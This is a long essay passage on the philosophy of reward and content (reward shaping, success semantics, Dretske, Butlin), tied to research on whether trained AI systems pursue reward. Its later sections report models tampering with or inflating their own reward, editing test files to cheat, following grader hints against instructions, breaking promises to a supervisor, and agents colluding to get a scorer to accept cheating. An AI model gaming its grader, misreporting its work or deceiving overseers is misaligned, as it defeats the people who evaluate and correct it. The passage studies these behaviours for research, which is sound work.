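Reward shaping is the standard example. Engineers often add extra rewards for progress, so that a system doesn't have to stumble on a distant goal before it learns anything. Carelessly chosen extras can distract it from the goal. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a way of adding them that is safe, which Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, restates. The designer assigns each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, the designer adds

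γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that, under standard conditions, any policy that is best with the extra rewards is also best without them.

Take three states in a row, A, B and C. The agent starts in A, the episode ends in C, and the ordinary reward is 1 for entering C and 0 otherwise. With γ at 0.9 and potentials of 0, 5 and 0, the new rewards are:

- for entering B from A: 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5
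- for entering C from B: 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4

The return from A is 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9, the same as before, when it was 0 + 0.9 × 1. Going to B and back to A earns a discounted total of 4.5 + 0.9 × (−5) = 0, because the reward for leaving B for A is −5. Reading these rewards as the agent's desires would therefore wrongly suggest that it longs for B and dreads C.

From B, the ordinary rewards give a return of 1 for going straight to C, 0.9 for waiting one step first, and 0.81 for going back to A and starting again. The shaped rewards give −4, −4.1 and −4.19. Each return is lower by 5, the potential of B, so the order is the same and going straight to C is still best.

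The penalty for leaving B is essential. If the designer had only added 4.5 for entering B, then starting from A, going straight to C would have a return of 5.4, while shuttling between A and B forever would have a return of about 23.7.

Wiewiora's own result is more surprising because it covers the whole of learning as well as the final best policy. He compares a Q-learner that receives the shaping rewards with one that instead starts with the potentials added to its estimates. In our example, the first learner's estimates all start at 0, while the second starts with estimates of 5 for every action in B. When the first goes from B to C, it compares a reward of −4 with its estimate of 0, a difference of −4. The second compares a reward of 1 with its estimate of 5, which is also a difference of −4. Wiewiora proves that, given the same experiences, the two learners always change their estimates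 by the same amounts. If they choose actions by the differences between their estimates, as almost all such learners do, they have the same probability of taking each action next. Two robots could therefore behave alike throughout training, though one received 4.5 for every visit to B and the other received nothing.

This is consistent with the theorem of Bowling and colleagues that preferences determine the reward function up to a change of scale, because their preferences cover every finite history, including one that stops at B. On the shaped rewards, a history that stops at B is worth 4.5 and one that goes on to C is worth 0.9, whereas on the ordinary rewards the first is worth nothing. An agent in this environment never gets to choose between stopping at B and going on, so this difference in preferences couldn't show in its behavior.

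The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers try to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how much ambiguity remains under several common assumptions about how the agent chooses. Watching the agent in several environments may remove some of it. They also cite work by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann on inferring an agent's rewards and its way of choosing from the same data, where degenerate solutions always fit. This is close to Papineau's complaint that success semantics has one equation with two unknowns.

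Besides shaping, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) covers another kind of change that makes no difference, which is changing the rewards for transitions that can't occur. In the crate robot's training, a lit room without a crate never occurred, so the developers could have set the reward for entering one to 1, 0 or −100 without affecting what the robot learned.

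### Wanting milk, but not any milk

Suppose we set returns aside and give the robot a plain desire for the crate. Whether getting the crate satisfies this desire may depend on how the robot gets it. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, argue that many desires are satisfied only when their object comes about in certain ways. They reject Whyte's natural assumption that a desire is satisfied however its object comes about.

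Their main example is Millie, who is eating a chocolate chip cookie and says that she wants to drink some milk. The only milk in the refrigerator is spoiled, and she leaves it there. Their argument is as follows:

1. If Millie had a desire that drinking any milk would satisfy, she would be disposed to do whatever she believed would lead to her drinking milk.
2. She believes that she could drink the spoiled milk, but she is not disposed to drink it.
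3. So she has no desire that drinking any milk would satisfy.
4. Yet she does want to drink milk.

One could reject the fourth step by saying that Millie was speaking loosely and really wants fresh milk. Grant and Phillips-Brown compare her with Brigitte, who lives just outside Paris and tells people at a party in London that she lives in Paris. Brigitte has to take this back if someone presses her, but Millie doesn't have to take back her claim to want milk, because she can want milk and also want fresh milk.

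One could also reject the second step. Perhaps Millie is disposed to drink the spoiled milk but stronger desires hold her back, just as Portia, who would love a Porsche, doesn't buy one because it would bankrupt her. Grant and Phillips-Brown reply that Portia finds the Porsche appealing, whereas nothing about the spoiled milk appeals to Millie. They also describe Trina, who wants a tree planted to hide her neighbour's plastic copy of Michelangelo's *David*. Only bonsais are available, and when someone offers to plant one for her at no cost or inconvenience, she doesn't care either way. Trina's case is stronger than Millie's because no contrary desire is holding Trina back, whereas Millie presumably does want to avoid being sick.

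If they are right, success semantics has to be more careful about what satisfies a desire. Suppose stale cookies would not satisfy the woman who goes to the cupboard. Going there satisfies her desire only if the cupboard has fresh cookies in it, so she seems to believe that it does, and her belief is false if the cookies are stale. But she might believe only that there are cookies in the cupboard and take their freshness for granted. A defender of success semantics can treat that assumption as a separate belief, like her belief about where the kitchen is. To tell the two beliefs apart, the theory needs cases where she has one without the other, such as when she thinks the cookies have gone stale and goes to the cupboard to throw them out.

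Reward functions can easily capture this kind of detail by assigning a different number to each way of reaching the crate. The developers could add 1 if the robot opens the door and 0.2 if it breaks the door down. In the thought experiment of Abel and colleagues, Alice can also rank whole sequences of states and actions, which lets her specify how Bob should reach a goal as well as which goal he should reach. Some of these rankings, again, cannot be expressed by any Markov reward.

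But does a robot that gets 0.2 for breaking down the door have its desire satisfied? Under Grant and Phillips-Brown's test, the answer depends on whether the robot is disposed to break the door down when it believes this is the only way to the crate. A robot that maximizes its return will do so if the alternative is to stand still and earn nothing, but not if it can earn 0.5 by waiting for a can. The answer therefore changes with the alternatives, even though the crate, the door and the reward for breaking it stay the same.

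Return also doesn't distinguish Portia, who is attracted to the Porsche but held back by the prospect of bankruptcy, from Millie, who was never attracted to the spoiled milk. Suppose that, after discounting, the Porsche adds 5 to Portia's return and bankruptcy subtracts 10, while the spoiled milk subtracts 5 from Millie's. Both actions have a return of −5, and in both cases it is best to do nothing. We also can't rely on the separate rewards to recover Portia's two desires, because shaping can move amounts from one step to another without changing which actions are best. If a trained system has two such desires, they must be two states inside it.

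## Whether trained systems pursue their reward

Training is meant to raise the return, but the resulting policy might pursue something else that happened to correlate with return during training. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that trained policies will not in general make reward their main aim, and much of the later work responds to him.

### What reward does to a policy

Turner's argument is about methods that adjust a policy directly. He gives the example of someone who goes for pizza with friends after work. The taste releases reward in the brain, and learning strengthens the thoughts and habits that led to it, such as the thought that the pizza shop is nearby or the habit of raising a slice to the mouth. None of these is a thought about reward. Turner suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" suggests something the learner must enjoy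 or want.

Someone could come to care about reward in this way, but only if thoughts about reward were already helping to produce the action. If he goes to the shop because he expects pizza to activate his reward circuitry, the reward strengthens that motive, but if he goes because he is hungry and likes his friends, it strengthens those motives instead. In the crate robot, the reward strengthens the weights that turn light under the left door into a movement to the left. Nothing in the policy is about the counter, so there is no interest in the counter to strengthen.

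Turner rejects the argument that, because training selects for policies that get a high reward, it should eventually produce policies that aim at reward. He replies that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that aim at it, which Papineau's chocolate example also illustrates. He adds that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for whatever always goes with it. If an agent is rewarded exactly when it reaches a certain place, and that place contains the only red object, selection favours reaching red objects as much as getting reward. The crate robot's training likewise favoured going to the crate, going to the lit room and raising the counter equally.

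This shows that selection gives no reason to expect a desire for reward in particular. It gives no reason to expect a desire for the crate either, so Turner needs a further argument that agents usually do not come to desire reward. He assumes that by the time an agent understands its own training, it already has other goals. An agent that wants trash put away would see that pressing a reward button would reinforce button-pressing and lead it to put away less trash in future, so it has a reason not to press the button. The argument also assumes that the agent cares about what it will do later.

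Some reinforcement learning algorithms are proven to eventually find the policy with the highest return. Turner argues that this doesn't settle whether trained systems pursue their reward, because the proofs don't apply to agents in the real world. They would imply, for example, that if a drug on the other side of the world were extremely rewarding, the agent would end up travelling there to take it. But they assume that the agent tries all its options, and a real agent that did this would soon destroy itself.

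### When the robot would count as a reward optimizer

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both. The agent need not represent reward explicitly or search for ways to get it.

The crate robot's developers could apply this by putting the crate in one room and connecting the counter to the other. The robot would go to whichever room was lit, so it would seem to prefer reward if that room had the counter and the crate if it had the crate. The word "reliably" rules out both conclusions. The robot is not a reward optimizer, because it can't tell from what it sees which room will raise the counter.

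Suppose the developers build a second robot that can also read a dial above each door. The dial reads high when entering that room would raise the counter. In training, the high dial, the light and the crate are always at the same door. Afterwards the developers separate them, and the robot goes to the door with the high dial every time, even when the crate is visible behind the other one. This is good evidence that it is a reward optimizer, but the robot might want only to go through doors with high dials, just as someone who can't recognize imitation cherries might want only a certain taste. To find out, the developers would have to disconnect the dial from the counter and let the robot discover the change. If it then ignored the dial and found another way to raise the counter, that would be much stronger evidence that it wanted the counter to go up.

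### Systems that plan for reward

Some systems pursue reward because their designers built them to. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, chooses a move by exploring possible continuations and estimating how likely each is to end in a win, which earns the reward. In a simpler example, a language model writes several answers to a question and a program returns the one that a reward model scores highest. Turner accepts that some systems of this kind optimize reward, and he later restricted his essay to methods that adjust a policy directly.

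Even with this restriction, such a method can train a network that itself pursues reward. Suppose there are two levers, and during training the left one gives a reward of 1 and the right one gives nothing. A simple network that receives no input learns to pull the left lever. If training stops and the rewards are then swapped, it keeps pulling the left lever forever. Even if training resumes, the network has to slowly unlearn this habit before it can learn to pull the right lever.

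Now suppose that the developers train a network with a memory, give it a record of its past rewards as input, and occasionally change which lever gives the reward as training goes on. After training, with the weights fixed, they change it again. The network pulls the left lever a few times, gets nothing, and switches to the right one. The same algorithm trained both networks, but reward only shaped the first one's behaviour, whereas the second uses it as evidence about what to do next. If the developers added an input that showed which lever currently gave the reward, the second network would learn to use that too, and could switch without first pulling the wrong lever.

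Success semantics can be applied to the second network because it has a state that changes when a lever stops giving reward. If the network wants reward, this state is a belief about which lever gives it. But the network might instead want the number 1 to appear in its input, whatever the levers do. The network can respond to reward only because the developers give it the reward as an observation, which most policies do not receive.

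### Models that have read about reward

Language models don't need to observe their rewards to think about them, because their first stage of training includes a great deal of text about reinforcement learning, reward and AI systems that seek it. In 2022 Turner argued that an agent early in training would not know about reward, so thoughts about reward could not yet influence its actions and be reinforced. He now withdraws this argument for language models, since they have the concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins. A model may already be considering what would score well, and if this helps it score well, training will strengthen the habit.

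For this and two other reasons, Turner considers a model that directly optimizes reward more likely than he did in 2022. A model may have learned from its training text the stereotype that smart AI systems always seek reward, and may act on it once it believes it is a smart AI system. He also thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a language model prioritize reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

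Turner stands by three claims. First, reward is not by definition what a trained agent pursues. Second, in realistic settings, a reward function does not represent a goal, and results on reward shaping support this. Third, reinforcement learning will not by itself produce systems whose main aim is the reward signal. Turner argues that widespread cheating by language models doesn't refute the third claim. For example, a model that has to write a program may copy the expected test results into its code instead of computing them. This is usually called reward hacking, but Turner prefers "specification gaming" because the model has found an unintended way to pass the tests and may not be pursuing the reward for passing.

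He also does not accept a model's written reasoning as proof. A model that writes that it should do something to get a higher reward might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating a pattern from its training text, pursuing reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward for its own sake.

Turner has said what would prove his third claim wrong. Someone would have to publish a credible demonstration of a system that meets three conditions:

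- Given a clear choice, it takes more reward without the task done over the task done without more reward, in over 70% of cases across varied tasks.
- It acquired this preference through ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward or demonstrations of doing so.
- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

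The third condition makes the test stricter than his definition. A system might always do what it expects its grader to reward, at the expense of the task, but never tamper with anything. It would be a reward optimizer by his definition, but it would not refute the prediction.

A second prediction also requires that the result not simply reflect what models have read about AI. The result could meet this condition if, for instance, it held in a model that never saw such text, or if it persisted after stereotypes about badly behaved AI were removed.

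### When the reward is within reach

The simplest experiments let a system tamper with its reward through an action that raises it directly. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) did this with agents in small puzzles, including one where they fetch a key to open a door. Their rewards were bounded and modelled on biological needs, so they could be satisfied. The agents solved the key puzzle in 71 of 80 runs without the tampering action, but in only 2 of the same 80 with it. In a harder puzzle, agents with the same kind of reward solved 20 of 20 runs without the tampering action and none with it, although the researchers had expected 6. Making the reward satisfiable did not stop the agents from tampering, which was easier than solving the puzzles.

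Turner anticipated that an agent that presses a reward button early in its training will learn to press it again, and he advised keeping the button out of reach until the agent could understand what pressing it would do. But an agent that learned to press the button this way may have only a habit, like the network that kept pulling the left lever.

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, let two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, grade their own work. "Wireheading" means manipulating the reward signal instead of doing the task, and the term comes from experiments in which rats stimulated electrodes in their own brains. Africa and Ting first prove a simple result. Suppose that the highest possible reward at each step is 1, that manipulation always earns it, and that honest work earns at most r, which is less than 1. With a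 discount of γ, the returns are:

- for always manipulating: 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)
- for one step of honest work, followed by manipulating: at most r + γ/(1 − γ)

If honest work earns at most r per step, manipulating earns at least 1 − r more, so the policy with the highest return always manipulates, whatever the discount. For example, if r is 0.2, each honest step earns at least 0.8 less than manipulating would.

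The experiment had three conditions. In the first, the models produced an answer and received an outside score of its quality as their reward. In the second, they also graded their own answers, but the grades did not affect the reward. In the third, the grades were the reward. The three tasks were classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news stories in one sentence. Training lasted 500 rounds.

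When Llama set its own reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05. With outside scores, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. The models were overconfident even when their grades did not affect the reward. In that condition, their grades for summaries exceeded their accuracy by about 0.55 on average, compared with 0.92 when the grades determined the reward, so control of the reward accounts for only part of the inflation. Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about three-quarters of the answers right.

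A model could learn to give itself high grades without wanting reward. Every response included a grade, so the model would inevitably give some high ones, and training then made them more frequent. Rewarding low grades and telling the model about the change would have better tested whether it wanted reward. A model that wanted reward would lower its grades immediately, while one that had only acquired a habit would keep giving high ones until further training changed it.

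Larger models have tampered less often with their reward. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues tried to lead Anthropic's language model Claude step by step towards modifying its own reward function. Turner counts only 8 modifications in about 33,000 trials and takes this as support for his prediction. But the study is over two years old, and a model might want reward and still not tamper, for example because it expected to be caught or thought that doing the task would bring enough reward.

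### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A better method would change only what the system believes about reward and see whether its behaviour changes too. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simple attempt. For example, the task might require an odd number, while a note in the prompt hints that the grader rewards even numbers. The researchers tested two checkpoints (saved copies) of OpenAI's o3 from its capabilities training, before any safety training, as well as the finished model. The later checkpoint followed the hint more often than the earlier one or the finished model. It sometimes still followed the hint when the researchers wrote it in an obscure programming language, told the model that following it would be misaligned, or warned the model that people would read its reasoning. In some cases it decided that the warning was a bluff.

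We don't know what the model believed about the hint. It might have taken the hint for the real instruction, or the whole prompt for a puzzle that called for cunning. In its reasoning, it repeatedly went through all the plausible interpretations. If we don't know the belief, we can't infer the desire from the action, which is Papineau's equation with two unknowns.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to fix the belief in advance. They trained models further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and academic papers, which took for granted that a grader rewarded a particular style of code. None of the documents described how AI models behaved, so the models had no behaviour to copy. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks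 and colleagues had used invented documents to give a model beliefs about what reward models prefer, and found that it then behaved accordingly.

In an early version of the experiment, Højmark and colleagues gave the models beliefs about only one party. This failed, because a model that read that the law required a certain style would infer that OpenAI's leadership must want it too. The same code could therefore come from a model that believed the grader liked the style and wanted reward, or from one that believed users liked it and wanted to please them. The researchers then made the two parties disagree. One copy of the model learned that the grader preferred list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and that users preferred for-loops, which are longer. A second copy learned the opposite. The measure is

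(rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users prefer loops) − (rate of comprehensions when users prefer them and the grader prefers loops)

A positive number means that the model sides with the grader.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. For example, when the documents set the grader against users, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 percentage points in the grader's favour. The evidence was weaker for the version trained to please users, whose gap leaned slightly towards the grader on three other sets of tasks. The researchers attributed this to weak training and the original model's existing lean.

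This check varies the desire while keeping the belief fixed, as the fourth requirement specifies, though it does so across three models. Given the same documents, a model that wants to please the grader writes comprehensions, and one that wants to please users writes loops. If each model gets what it wants when the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, success semantics can assign that content to their shared beliefs. But the researchers instead took the content from the words of the documents and used it to work out the desire.

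They then tested four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training. In 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader grew during training, whether the grader was compared with the users, the leadership or a fictional European law. This increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. The gaps between the other parties changed much less.

In a test of honesty, the model needed a tool to finish a coding task, but could get it only by promising a supervisor never to use it. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, but only 9% of the time when they said that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had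 seen any documents, so the large change came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty.

The team also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the test files. The average gap in favour of the grader on comprehensions was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 15 and 2 points. The documents did not mention editing test files, so the models had apparently learned something broader than that one way of cheating.

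These results are the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model care what its grader rewards, but they don't meet Turner's three conditions. In the coding tasks, the model could do what was asked in either style, so it never had to choose between reward and the task. In the promise test, breaking the promise was the way to finish the task. The models did not tamper with a reward signal in either experiment. The results also come from a single training run, the tasks were mostly short, and training on the documents may have changed more than the intended belief. Still, the results are strong evidence against the idea that reward only shapes a model's habits and never features in its reasons.

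### Reward, score and what they are for

Højmark and colleagues measure sensitivity to graders of all kinds, including programs that score tests and monitors that watch a model after its release. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes three things that a model sensitive to graders might want: reward on the current training episode, the return on a single action, and being selected for deployment. When a language model gets one reward at the end of an episode, as is standard, the return on every action equals the reward on the episode, so a model that wanted either one would behave the same way. A model that wanted to be deployed might give up reward if this made its deployment more likely.

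A model that wants reward could want any of several numbers. Redwood Research points out that a model might try to raise the reward recorded in the log files without affecting the reward that the learning algorithm uses. Training would not reinforce this, so a desire for the logged reward is less likely to survive than a desire for the reward the algorithm uses. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes teaching models to want to score well on the current task, where the score is a function of the model's output and not a number stored anywhere. A model with this desire would have no reason to break into the computer that holds its reward.

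A model could also want any of these as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. The measurements by Højmark and colleagues can't distinguish this from wanting reward for its own sake. In the discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, one of the researchers reaches the same conclusion about o3's late checkpoint, saying "we can't tell what it is". A model that wants reward as a means may think about it just as often as one that wants it as an end.

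Redwood Research describes an "honest test" that might help, in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own training on an isolated computer and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that wants only reward on the current episode should accept, while one with longer plans might decline to avoid revealing them. But a model that doesn't believe the offer may decline regardless of what it wants, so the test again depends on knowing the model's beliefs.

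### How common reward optimizers are

Reasoning about graders is common in training and apparently rare in ordinary use. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen had increased during the capabilities training of o3 and newer models. In tests designed to bring it out, Højmark and colleagues found such reasoning in 30–32% of transcripts from two o3 checkpoints, and final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. OpenAI's figures for actual use are about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of internal coding traffic and 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample from ChatGPT. The researcher who quotes these figures in the discussion of the toy environment thinks the rates would have been higher around the time of o3.

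A model can also be aware of a grader without acting on that awareness. A comment on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a shorter account of the same study, quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026). Anthropic found internal signs that the model expected to be graded, even when it did not say so, and judged that most of the time this was only a passive belief. The internal representations of this belief were less active in deployment than in training. Suppressing them lowered the model's reward in training, but mainly changed its style and presentation, and did not make it behave markedly worse.

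*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that during an evaluation, not training, OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 worked together for days to get the program that scored them to accept cheating. This shows a sustained interest in the score, but not whether the agents valued the score itself or thought the task required a high score.

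Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misalignment of current models as "somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like a desire to do well in training and evaluations. None of these studies shows a language model that reliably prefers reward to everything else. But some models have something like a desire for a grader's approval, which influences some of their actions, particularly on tasks that resemble their training. That is enough for success semantics, because a desire can help fix the content of a belief without being the agent's only desire.

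### What L would mean in a reward optimizer

Suppose the robot with the dials is a true reward optimizer, and L is the state that arises when the left dial is high and makes the robot go left. Then L is true if and only if going left raises the counter, whether the counter works by a pressure plate or a light sensor.

The content of L depends on which number the robot wants. Suppose a fault makes the log record 1 for entering the left room while the learning algorithm receives 0. L is true if the robot wants a high number in the log, but false if it wants the reward that the algorithm uses. If it wants to score well by the developers' rule, and that rule is about the crate, L is true only if going left counts as a success under the rule, whatever the two numbers are. If the robot wants reward only as a means to being deployed, L can still be about the counter, but the robot must also believe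 that raising the counter leads to deployment. That belief can be false while L is true, in which case the robot gets its reward but is not deployed.

A language model that wanted only reward could have much richer beliefs than the robot. A belief that the grader likes single quotation marks would affect all the Python the model wrote, and would combine with its beliefs about the program it was writing. It would be harder to establish that the model had beliefs about people. If the grader always rewarded what users wanted, believing that users want loops and believing that the grader rewards loops would lead to the same actions, so success semantics could not distinguish the two beliefs. If the grader ignored what users wanted, and nothing else the model was rewarded for depended on it, a state that registered users' wishes would not affect what the model did. Success semantics would then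 give no reason to think that the state was about users.

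## Reward that stops when training ends

The developers removed the crate robot's counter before deploying the robot. If the robot wants that counter to go up, nothing it does can satisfy that desire, and every belief it acts on is false. The same is true of any other system that wants reward and is deployed without it.

This may be the right result for a system that really wants reward. A rat that keeps pressing a bar after the experimenter has emptied the food dispenser is wrong about what pressing will bring. But trained systems do some things well in deployment and others badly, and the argument gives the same result for both.

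One reply is that the truth of L depends on what would have been rewarded. L is then true if and only if going left would have raised the counter, had it still been there. This restores the difference between good days and bad ones. On the day of the empty room, L is false if the counter worked by a pressure plate and true if it worked by a light sensor.

Anyone who gives this reply needs to say which counter they mean, because developers often change the reward during training. Suppose the developers first rewarded the robot for approaching any door, to get it moving, and later only for entering the correct room. Approaching the wrong door would then have been rewarded under the first scheme but not the second. A counter can also respond to things nobody thought of. If a cat goes to sleep on the left-hand pressure plate, going left would have raised the counter, so L is true even though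 there is no crate in the room.

The more serious problem is that a reward the robot would have received does not satisfy a desire for reward. If a firm goes bankrupt before paying a worker, she does not get the wages she wants, even though the firm would have paid her had it survived. So the reply replaces the robot's desire for reward with a desire to be in rooms of the kind that used to raise the counter, and reward only gives that desire its content. That may well be an improvement, but it does not explain why a counter that is now in a storeroom should have any bearing on what the robot wants today.

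The philosopher Rosa Cao describes a proposal on which a trait's function depends only on the present. The function is what the trait is under selection pressure to do, and facts about the environment determine that pressure at each moment, much as electrical sources determine a field. She extends the idea to learning. During training the robot is under this kind of pressure, since a plate would push it towards crates if crates and lights ever stopped appearing together. Once the weights are frozen, the pressure ends. The proposal therefore seems to imply that the robot has a function only during training, which is the original problem again.

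### How an indicator becomes a belief

Historical theories make content depend on the learning or selection that produced a state. Removing the counter cannot affect them, because the history has already happened. Fred Dretske's account of belief is the best known of those that rely on learning, and Stephen Stich sets it out with a rat in a box, where pressing a bar produces food whenever a light is on:

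- The rat has a perceptual state, C, that indicates that the light is on. Before the experiment C has no connection with pressing bars.
- The rat presses the bar at various times and gets food only when the light is on. Conditioning forges a link, so that C now causes pressing.
- C came to cause pressing because it indicates the light. Indicating the light is therefore now its function.
- A state with the function of indicating something represents that thing. Since C also shapes what the rat does, it is a belief that the light is on, or at least a "proto-belief".

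C can be wrong because it has a function. If a reflection sets it off in the dark, C has failed to perform that function. C keeps the function after the food stops, for as long as it still causes the rat to press.

Dretske's account and success semantics assign C different contents. If the light comes on after the experimenter has emptied the dispenser, C is true on Dretske's account, because the light is on. On success semantics, if the rat wants food and C does nothing except make it press the bar, C is false, because pressing brings no food. The two accounts would differ less if C also helped the rat find its way about the box, because success semantics could then separate a belief about the light from a belief about what the bar does.

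Butlin condenses Dretske's account into three conditions: internal states of some type are correlated with a feature of the environment, the system learns to produce a certain output when it is in those states, and it learns this in part because of the correlation. L meets all three, but they don't always settle which feature it is about. If the counter worked by a light sensor, the crate had no part in the learning and L is about the light. If it worked by a plate, L's correlation with the crate helps to explain why the robot was rewarded for going left. But L was correlated with the crate only through the light, so the light helps to explain it too. Both features then qualify, because the correlation only has to explain the learning in part, so on the day of the empty room L could be true if it is about one and false if it is about the other.

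Dretske would not have applied the account to the robot. In 1993, as Butlin notes with some surprise, he wrote that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence must be the product of learning and an artificial thing is not. Yet he had already discussed learning in artificial neural networks. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?*, a reply published the same year, distinguishes acquiring a state that represents something from having a state that comes to represent something. An engineer could build states into a machine, and they could come to represent something later, when the machine began to interact with its surroundings. The rat's C is like this, because the rat had C before it saw the bar.

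Daniel Dennett asked why the connection has to come from learning, when evolution or a designer could have set it up. The quick answer is that if learning weren't required, thermostats would act on thoughts, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying as it stands but grants Dretske the point for the sake of argument. *The Necessity of Learning for Agency* (Räz 2016) argues more directly that an agent must have control and that control comes from learning. A frozen policy could meet that requirement if control acquired earlier still counts.

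### Functions from feedback, and goals

Dretske's account is a special case of a broader idea about functions. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is, roughly, the effect that explains why the thing is there. This works for hearts and can openers, but it also applies to a leaking gas hose that survives because the gas poisons anyone who comes to mend it. Poisoning people is surely not the hose's function. Nicholas Shea, whose account Butlin takes up, names particular processes that confer functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback, instead of looking for a better formula. Both processes can make a feature persist because of what it brings about, and both build complicated systems that reliably reach the same outcome.

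For the robot, the feature is the set of weights that turns light on the left into a movement to the left. It persisted because of a chain of effects: the robot passed through the door, entered the lit room, got near the crate, and raised the counter. On Butlin's version, a feature's function is the effect that made it persist by contributing to the right kind of feedback. This suggests an effect earlier in the chain than raising the counter, but entering the lit room and getting near the crate both remain candidates.

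Something can have a function without having a goal. A heart, for example, has a function but doesn't want anything. Butlin argues that Dretske's conditions miss this difference. AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, learned from correctly labelled pictures. Some pattern of activity in it correlates with pictures of pandas, and training made that pattern produce the answer "panda" because of this correlation. So AlexNet meets all three conditions, though it does not seem to pursue any goal.

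AlexNet's answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, whereas an action in reinforcement learning can affect later inputs. A good learner exploits this, as the can robot does by recharging before its battery runs out. Butlin therefore requires that the learning be sensitive to instrumental value, which means that the process that shapes the outputs must take in information about how they affect later inputs, and must work to promote some kind of feedback over a whole episode of interaction.

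This amendment has the awkward result that two crate robots could walk through the door in exactly the same way, yet only one would be an agent. Butlin denies that systems for "bandit" problems, in which one picks repeatedly among options that give reward at different rates, are generally agents, because their choices don't change the situation. If the training algorithm treats "go left" as one choice with an immediate reward, the robot's problem is much like a bandit problem, and the robot is not an agent. If the algorithm treats each step towards the door as a separate action, the early steps get no reward and persist only because they lead to the room, so the robot is an agent.

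### Frozen systems

Butlin considers two ways of deciding whether a system is still an agent once its weights are fixed. The first is that an agent is anything able to learn in the right way. A network would then be an agent before training begins, when it acts at random, and would stop being one when it is released. The second is that an agent is anything that performs actions, and an output is an action if the right sort of learning explains it. A network would then become an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does, and would remain one when it can no longer learn. Butlin sees some attraction in the first view but chooses the second.

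He gives two reasons. First, being an agent means being subject to standards of success, and past learning can supply those standards, as past selection supplies the standard by which a heart can fail. Second, we are interested in agents because they perform actions, and not everything an agent does is an action, so a theory needs an account of action in any case. He also answers those who would look at what happens inside the system when it acts, such as reasoning on the spot. Neither AlexNet nor DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games from the score, does much reasoning before it produces an output, so an account based on reasoning would have trouble telling them apart, although they produce their outputs for very different reasons.

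All this makes it plausible that a frozen system can act. It is much less clear that this gives success semantics the desire it needs. The goal of Butlin's agents is greater reward over an episode, and if the robot's actions succeed only when they bring greater reward, the argument about the missing counter applies as before. Butlin also warns that he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal's behaviour to be goal-directed instead of habitual. A system can have a goal in his sense even if nothing inside it represents that goal. So his account drops the requirement that a desire be at work in the agent when it acts. To keep that requirement, a historical theorist has to say that training gave content to some state that now moves the robot, and then identify that state.

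Dispositional theories, by contrast, hold that a state's content depends on what it is now disposed to cause, so whatever moves the robot automatically meets the requirement about being at work. They have difficulty with the requirement that something other than the beliefs fix what the desire is for. Suppose a robot wants the crate and wrongly believes that the crate is on the left. Its desire then causes it to enter the empty room on the left. To avoid concluding that the robot wanted the empty room, the theorist has to set aside cases in which it acts on a false belief, which requires already knowing what the robot believes. Some would accept this and define beliefs and desires together, but that allows the many rival interpretations that Papineau complained of.

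Some philosophers also try to keep functions without the history. In *Teleosemantics without Etiology*, Nanay replaces the historical notion of function in theories of content with a different one, and restricts how much those theories are meant to explain. In *The Modal Theory of Function Is Not about Functions*, Artiga replies that the property Nanay describes is not the one scientists attribute when they say that something has a function.

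### A network that arose by chance

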